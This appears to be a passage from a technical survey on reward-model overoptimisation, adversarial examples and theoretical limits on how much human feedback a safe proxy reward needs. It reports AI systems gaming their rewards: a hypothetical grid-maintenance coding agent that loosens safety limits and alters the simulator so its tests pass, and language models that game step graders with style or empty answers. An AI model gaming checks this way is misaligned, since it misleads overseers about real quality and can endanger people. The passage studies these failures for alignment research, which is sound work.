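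But a real class occupies a tiny part of the cube, so U is enormous and the guarantee can become meaningless. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of dimensions but not the subject matter. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most of the theorems assume. Adversarial examples still became easier to make across a wide range of networks, including those designed to resist them, although the classes' shrinking share of the space could in principle have made robust classification easier.

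The theorems' conclusion therefore held in the experiments even though their main assumption failed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not determine whether this was due to how geometry interacts with the data or to the design of the networks. They also found that making a network assign an image to one chosen class required only slightly more change to the image than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed as resolution increased. This matters for optimisation because an optimiser needs an upward error, not just any error.

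### Patterns that are real but easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the right answer, whereas the accounts so far treat them as mistakes about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including ones that people can't see.

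The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

When trained with randomly chosen new labels, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier. A harder version of the experiment gave every image of one class the same new label, so that the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images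 correctly.

They then tried the reverse, modifying the training images to keep only the features used by a network that resists attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on the modified images was right 48% of the time under small attacks, compared with about 4% for one trained the same way on the original images. This suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from the data, which the sphere theorem does not predict.

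The features account also predicts that adversarial examples should transfer from one network to another, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with examples made for the original classifier. (Goodfellow and colleagues had also predicted transfer, on the grounds that different models learn similar weights.)

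If the features account is right, more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the patterns would still predict the new labels. Answer length, the example Gao and colleagues used, could be such a pattern for a reward model.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common these are. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They call an altered image a bug if it fools only the original network. One that also changes the other networks' answers probably exploits a pattern in the data.

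On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples had little effect on the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to need smaller changes, while stronger attacks mostly exploit shared patterns. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, images designed to fool only one network regained their original label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time.

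Crawford and colleagues also repeated the rewriting experiment and found much weaker protection against a stronger attack. Their network was right only 2% of the time, compared with 62% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken such a gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a classifier robust, but Crawford and colleagues found that the network had learned non-robust features again from the rewritten images. A designer who removes these features from the data therefore can't assume that a network trained on it won't use them.

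### How much of image space counts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli asked which of all possible images a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample these images, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels, keeping every value within the valid range, to raise the network's confidence in the class until that confidence exceeds 90%.

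They then estimate how many dimensions a collection of such images fills. One of their measures uses the variances λ of the images along perpendicular directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

One measure of how many dimensions a set of images fills equals k if the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. By this measure, the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy confidently assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the classifier's images and about 20 for the photographs. For ImageNet's larger images, a standard classifier's images filled more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs filled about 20.

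The results were similar for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Photographs usually score about 0.3 against a short description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues looked for images that scored at least 0.6. The images they found looked like noise and filled more than 135,000 dimensions, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Someone who used this score to search for a picture of a bedroom could get noise that scored twice as high as a typical photograph, so the designer has to restrict the search to photographs by some other means.

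To explain why this makes a classifier fragile, they calculated the distance from a random point in a D-dimensional cube to a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions and a typical radius of R. The average squared distance is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The squared difference between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate. A d-dimensional ellipsoid has no extent in the other D − d dimensions, so the squared distance there remains, which gives the first term. The second term is the squared distance that remains within the d dimensions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

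This shows the direction of the effect but does not explain why adversarial examples are as close as they are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a standard attack on CIFAR-10, which can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255, moves an image by at most about 1.7.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they resist attack. As predicted, the more robust classifiers confidently accepted images from fewer dimensions, and random noise was further from the images they accepted. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet.

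The link between dimension and distance is partly a result of the method. Random noise already fills nearly every dimension, so if the search needs to change it only slightly, the resulting images will also fill nearly every dimension. The link with robustness is more informative, but it is a correlation. None of the developers had trained their classifier to accept fewer dimensions, and the training that made some classifiers robust could have separately reduced the number of dimensions they accept.

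Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why robust networks accept a region with so many fewer dimensions. But a network that had stopped relying on patterns invisible to people would probably also reject more noise, so the two explanations may describe the same change. Trying to reduce the dimension directly, without training on adversarial examples, would help to distinguish them.

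Even the most robust classifiers in the comparison accepted images from about 250 dimensions, and most of those images still looked like noise. The recognisable ones came from a few classes whose images filled unusually few dimensions. In one classifier that resisted 71% of attacks, the images for deer, dogs and horses filled 80 to 140 dimensions, and some of the samples looked like the animals.

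## Why feedback cannot cover a large space of outcomes

If a learned model has errors close to most inputs, collecting more judgements can correct some of them but cannot cover every possible output. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, while feedback grows one judgement at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, and a million comparisons cover at most two million of them, or 0.08%. Each extra token multiplies the number of texts by 50,000, so there were more than 10^200 possible texts for the 48-token Reddit summaries. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^48 sensible summaries.

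A single error in a proxy may be enough for a strong optimiser to produce a very bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains crash. A proxy that copies the first three ratings but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three of the four settings, yet an optimiser that follows it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy can be wrong about only one state and still lead to the worst possible result. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it.

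The amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy needs to be safe matters more than the number of possible outputs, because a simple rule can cover any number of outputs. If people cared only about brevity, "shorter is better" would rank every text correctly.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum. In their model, the true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The designer sets a proxy r without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

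The mutual information I(r*; r) measures how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who describes the preferences in a message of k bits can't produce a proxy with more than k bits of information about them. If the designer chooses the pairs to compare in advance, each comparison supplies at most one bit, so a million comparisons supply at most 125 kilobytes. Unreliable labels supply less, at most 0.19 bits each if they are right 75% of the time. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human judgement as a channel with limited capacity, which sets a minimum error that extra labels alone can't remove.

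An agent can fall short of the ideal without doing harm, so Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected value that a fully informed agent achieves when it optimises a reward unrelated to anyone's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

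Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these baselines. An uninformed policy would meet the threshold, so in this model only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. The same researchers revised the baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The first is now what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the second is a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the first baseline but far better than the second.

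Theorem 1 of the earlier paper states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must satisfy

I(r*; r) ≥ (1/p) · d(V† ‖ b).

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The function d(x ‖ y) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y:

d(x ‖ y) = x·log₂(x/y) + (1 − x)·log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The quantity p measures attainability. Each outcome has some probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these averages is p.

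The factor d is roughly the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome, and it grows as arbitrary outcomes get worse. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the proxy has to identify. Identifying only one is not enough, because it may be impossible in the agent's environment, and the agent will then pursue the outcome the proxy ranks next.

A toy case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. Most policies lead to safe outcomes, so random behaviour is safe 95% of the time. The designer wants the optimising agent to be safe at least 90% of the time.

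Suppose each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000, and only outcomes with one randomly drawn label are attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first for nearly all 1,000 labels. Raising the chance of this from 1% to 90% for a single label takes at least d(0.9 ‖ 0.01), or 5.5 bits. The labels have no outcomes in common and the rewards are independent, so all 1,000 labels together take at least about 5,500 bits.

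This bound does not include the number of possible outputs. A chatbot that always faces the same prompt can write any reply, so p is 1, and a few bits may be enough to pick out one safe reply, such as a polite refusal. If the prompts vary and the chatbot doesn't control them, an outcome consists of a prompt and a reply, and p is the probability of the most common prompt. If that probability were one in a million and the other numbers stayed the same, the proxy would need at least 5.5 million bits. Under this theorem, there isn't enough feedback because there are too many situations, each needing its own safe answer.

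Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix this failure after noticing it, but could not list every such failure in advance.

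They suggest that specifying one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate seems too high, because the bound counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, finding one would take about 20 bits, and a billion outcomes would take 2.5 gigabytes. A million comparisons can supply far less than that. But the bound includes information from every source, and developers pretrain language models on terabytes of human text.

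### A little optimisation can still help

A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose the mixture P that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the starting mixture, and as λ rises it moves towards policies with high proxy reward. The theorem states that for any positive limit on the number of bits, some proxy within that limit, used with some λ above zero, gives a higher expected true value than V₀.

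The proof uses a proxy equal to η·r* plus independent noise, where a smaller η means fewer bits. As λ rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others.

But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. The gain may be tiny when η is small, and a designer can't use the result to work out how much pressure is too much.

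An older result by Joar Skalse and colleagues also supports limiting what the agent can choose. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorems and corrects one. If the available policies include some policy and every small variation of it, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the available policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. With a finite set of policies, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that does neither.

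### When one judgement informs another

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a judgement about one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models would be useless under this assumption, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

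They argue that this barely helps the coding agent, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If this is always true, a group is no more attainable than any of its members, and 1/p stays in the millions or billions. That conclusion assumes narrow groups. A group as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody interferes with its safety limits" would be attainable in almost any environment, and the bound would fall to a few bits. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can learn such broad categories and apply them correctly in unfamiliar situations.

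In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) work out exactly when a finite amount of feedback is enough. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good response to any prompt with probability at least γ. The learner sees several correctly labelled responses to each of many prompts and must then pick a good response from a new set.

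Finite feedback is enough if and only if a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. Take a list of choices, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one good and one bad. Suppose every combination of right answers is possible given what the learner knows in advance, so the learner cannot use some of the answers to infer the rest. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list. If rewards are independent and the number of prompts is unlimited, the dimension is infinite, so no finite amount of feedback is enough.

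If the dimension is finite, the number of prompts people need to label grows roughly in proportion to it, regardless of how many responses are possible. The learner also needs enough samples from the reference to include a good response. If γ is 10% and the allowed failure rate is 1%, 53 samples per prompt are enough.

Ordinary reward modelling can fail even when the dimension is zero. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, each prompt has two possible responses, and the learner knows in advance that the first is always good, so it needs no feedback to pick that response whenever it appears. But a good-or-bad reward function fitted to the data may also rate the second response as good on every new prompt, which can lead the designer to pick that response when it is bad. Hanneke and colleagues' method instead learns to compare pairs of responses and picks the winner of a tournament among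 the samples.

Other results show that structure matters more than the number of outcomes. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for a reward built from d known features, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with d. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a human and an AI, both ideal reasoners, who exchange messages until they roughly agree about an objective. If they start with the same prior beliefs, an earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson limits the number of messages regardless of how many states the world could be in. Otherwise, Nayebi's guarantee needs a number of messages proportional to the number of states, and a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states.

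Real reward models do generalise. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models predicted labellers' choices between new summaries well, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons are harder to over-optimise. But the image classifiers in the previous section also handled new photographs well, and they still confidently assigned noise to classes such as "cat". The assumption of independent rewards is clearly too pessimistic for outputs like those in the training data, but nobody knows how inaccurate it is for outputs that only a strong optimiser would find.

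### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it ignores something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, each attribute has a minimum, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

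Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards the two rewarded attributes, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Neth's example of happiness and beauty works in the same way.

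The minimum of an omitted attribute may be tolerable, so reaching it isn't necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a low enough minimum can make the loss as large as one likes, but only if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each gain in a rewarded attribute becomes worth less while the sacrifices continue.

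Keeping the omitted attributes constant would solve the problem in their model, because every gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but it is hard to know what to keep constant. People could also update the proxy regularly to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

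*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats the same problem as a contract that measures only part of a job. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several kinds of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent partly shares the designer's goals and partly follows the evaluation, so it puts less effort than the designer would like into the kinds of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover.

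The loss can be small. Suppose two kinds of quality matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. An agent that weights the evaluation and the designer's goals equally spends 20% of its effort on the unmeasured kind instead of the ideal 50%, but total quality falls by only 5%. Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one, so their theorem doesn't show that using the agent does any harm. They also acknowledge that the distortion shrinks if work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

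They predict that the problem will grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs creates something new to check, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero.

A single score for the whole task could cover every interaction at once if it responded correctly to each kind of quality. Training a reward model on whole outputs is an attempt to produce such a score. Wang and Huang object that a single number measures only one dimension of quality. But the designer's true objective in their model is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly.

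Both models also assume that the proxy ignores some attributes completely. A reward model that processes a whole answer may respond to everything people care about but combine those attributes wrongly. Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out such proxies. Cross and colleagues have since found conditions under which a proxy can depend on every attribute and still lead to catastrophe.

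## What happens when a reward model is optimised

The theorems so far show that a proxy can fail under strong optimisation, but only experiments can show how soon a real reward model fails. The direct method is to optimise a policy harder and harder and have people rate its output at every stage, which takes an enormous number of ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the need for most of these human ratings by using a second reward model to rate the output instead.

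### A gold reward model in place of people

OpenAI had trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on human judgements for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues treated this model's scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and the standard deviation is 1.

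As the optimisation got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For example, one question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", while best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

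Results for single questions are noisy, so the trend is clear only in averages over many questions. For this question, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which both models scored higher than any other answer. Most people would probably still prefer the sponge answer, so the gold model is imperfect too.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

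Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the curves to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

The square root is easy to explain when optimisation is light. Suppose a policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(t·r), where r is the proxy score and t is the optimisation strength. For small t, the expected true value rises by about t times the covariance between the true value and the proxy, and the KL divergence is about t²·Var(r)/2. Doubling t therefore doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) also derives the next term, giving A·√KL + B·KL. This has the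 same form as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −β.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold score peaks there at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.45 with best-of-25, and best-of-22,000 is no better than a single sample.

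For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β·log d, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score peaks there, at β times that distance. The gain disappears at e times the peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0.

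Gao et al. chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to data already collected, but the extrapolation is modest, because 60 times as many samples raise d, the square root of the KL divergence, only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula was not tested this way, although fits to the early part of a run also predicted later scores. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

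The same rise and fall occurs in other set-ups. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge and studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), test scores under a Bradley-Terry reward model improved until training step 2,100 and then declined. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the pattern in counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score climbed steadily while results on separate benchmarks began to fall.

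### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The predicted peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves it a long way. If β drops from a third of α to a quarter, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400. They attribute the fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to proxies that stop working outside their training distribution. If the proxy's errors were just independent normal noise, the variance-ratio formula derived earlier implies that the gold score would keep rising forever.

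More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeating the same data barely helped. Four passes over those 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

A larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes compared, peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger one did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of four sizes against a judge that reasons before it answers. The largest, with 8 billion parameters,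 peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Because these results are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, the larger policies may have peaked earlier only because they moved further with each step.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. With the penalty, training settled closer to the starting policy. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The proxy score at that divergence was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between predicted and actual quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement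 Learning from Human Feedback*, however, a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, though it can take more training steps to reach that divergence.

Gao and colleagues also warn that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. As in the summarisation work, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and it needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm. Yet a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats could therefore be too loose for best-of-n but needlessly strict for reinforcement learning. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement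 learning reached a higher peak.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives a prediction about fresh feedback. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages, and before each stage train a new reward model on comparisons of the current policy's outputs. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

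Using k stages instead of one long run adds β·d·log k to the predicted true reward. The stages recover some of what the proxy loses outside its training distribution, but they do not help with ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the formula is not valid at short distances.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence in nats.

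Their theoretical model resembles the one Marklund and colleagues used for catastrophe. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the stock relevant. The comparisons come first, before anyone knows the prompt. For any policy that uses them, the average gain over a policy that ignores rewards is at most

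σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets two separate limits. The first comes from the KL budget. A policy that ignores rewards gets a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, a shift of K nats from that policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the truly best of about 2pM responses, and the maximum of N normal draws averages no more than σ√(2·log N). The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where nothing better than average is available. Since both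 limits hold, the gain can't exceed the smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling. Their method uses all the comparisons on one group of about √(2M) responses and compares every pair in it, which ranks the whole group. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, the gain is then at least about σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this lower bound and the ceiling eventually differ by a factor of at most √2.

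The table shows the ceiling for p = 1%. The third column gives the budget at which the data replaces the KL divergence as the limit. The last column gives the n for which best-of-n uses that budget.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain (in units of σ) | KL budget | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 nats | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 nats | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 nats | 5,400 |
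| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 nats | 54,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by 20%, but the next tenfold increase raises it by only 14%. Each further improvement of the same size requires many times more labels.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM). A lower budget wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons allow K to rise by 2.3 nats, or n to increase tenfold. If the truth is closer to the floor than to the ceiling, K should rise by only about half as much. Since nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

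The theorem's proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, which is the correction Smith and Winkler proposed. Under that proxy, a larger budget eventually stops helping but never does harm, so overoptimisation does not occur. A network fitted to comparisons has no such guarantee. The evidence that exceeding the budget is harmful comes from experiments like Gao and colleagues'.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For ten of the smallest proxies, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in log M explained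 99.0%, one in √M 80%, and one in M 57%.

The results are strong evidence of slow, logarithmic growth but only weak evidence for the square root, because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and follows almost the same line as log M. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels had no noise. When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, the law still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The smooth trend from 600 comparisons upwards suggests that the threshold of 2,000 is not universal.

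The theoretical model does not literally describe these experiments. None of the test responses appeared in any training comparison, so if rewards were independent, as the model assumes, the proxies should have gained nothing. The model represents generalisation between prompts only through one number, p. The law is well supported as an empirical pattern, but the proof doesn't explain why it holds for neural networks. Aouad and colleagues also haven't tested the law with human preferences or trained policies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, and a real training run can use KL divergence far less efficiently.

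### Reward models that grade reasoning steps

Overoptimisation is easier to see in mathematics, because anyone can check the final answer. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and developers use such models to train reasoning or to guide a search. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They did this with two process reward models, both of which give scores from 0 to 1.

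With the first grader, from the Skywork family, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4%. The second grader, from the Qwen family, penalises wrong steps in a solution but does not reward progress. Its score reached a perfect 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had come to write only a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it.

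Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain under the Skywork grader depended on style. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after it. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.47, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because so few of the answers were right.

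Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork grader by only 0.02 on average, but after optimisation the same kind of edit lowered scores by 0.17 points. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the grader was insensitive to style.

The policy in these experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly solve AIME problems to begin with, so the results show high scores without improvement more clearly than they show lost ability. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does report lost ability. Under two existing kinds of step grader, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on the task fell and the outputs became repetitive.

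Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this kind of failure rarely looks like total collapse in large models, which instead learn to look good to the evaluator. Step graders seem to be an exception. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a standard step grader collapsed at around iteration 30 and began to give empty or extremely short answers. Such collapses are easy to notice, but long, fluent and wrong solutions are harder to catch without an answer key.

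### Gold models and human judges

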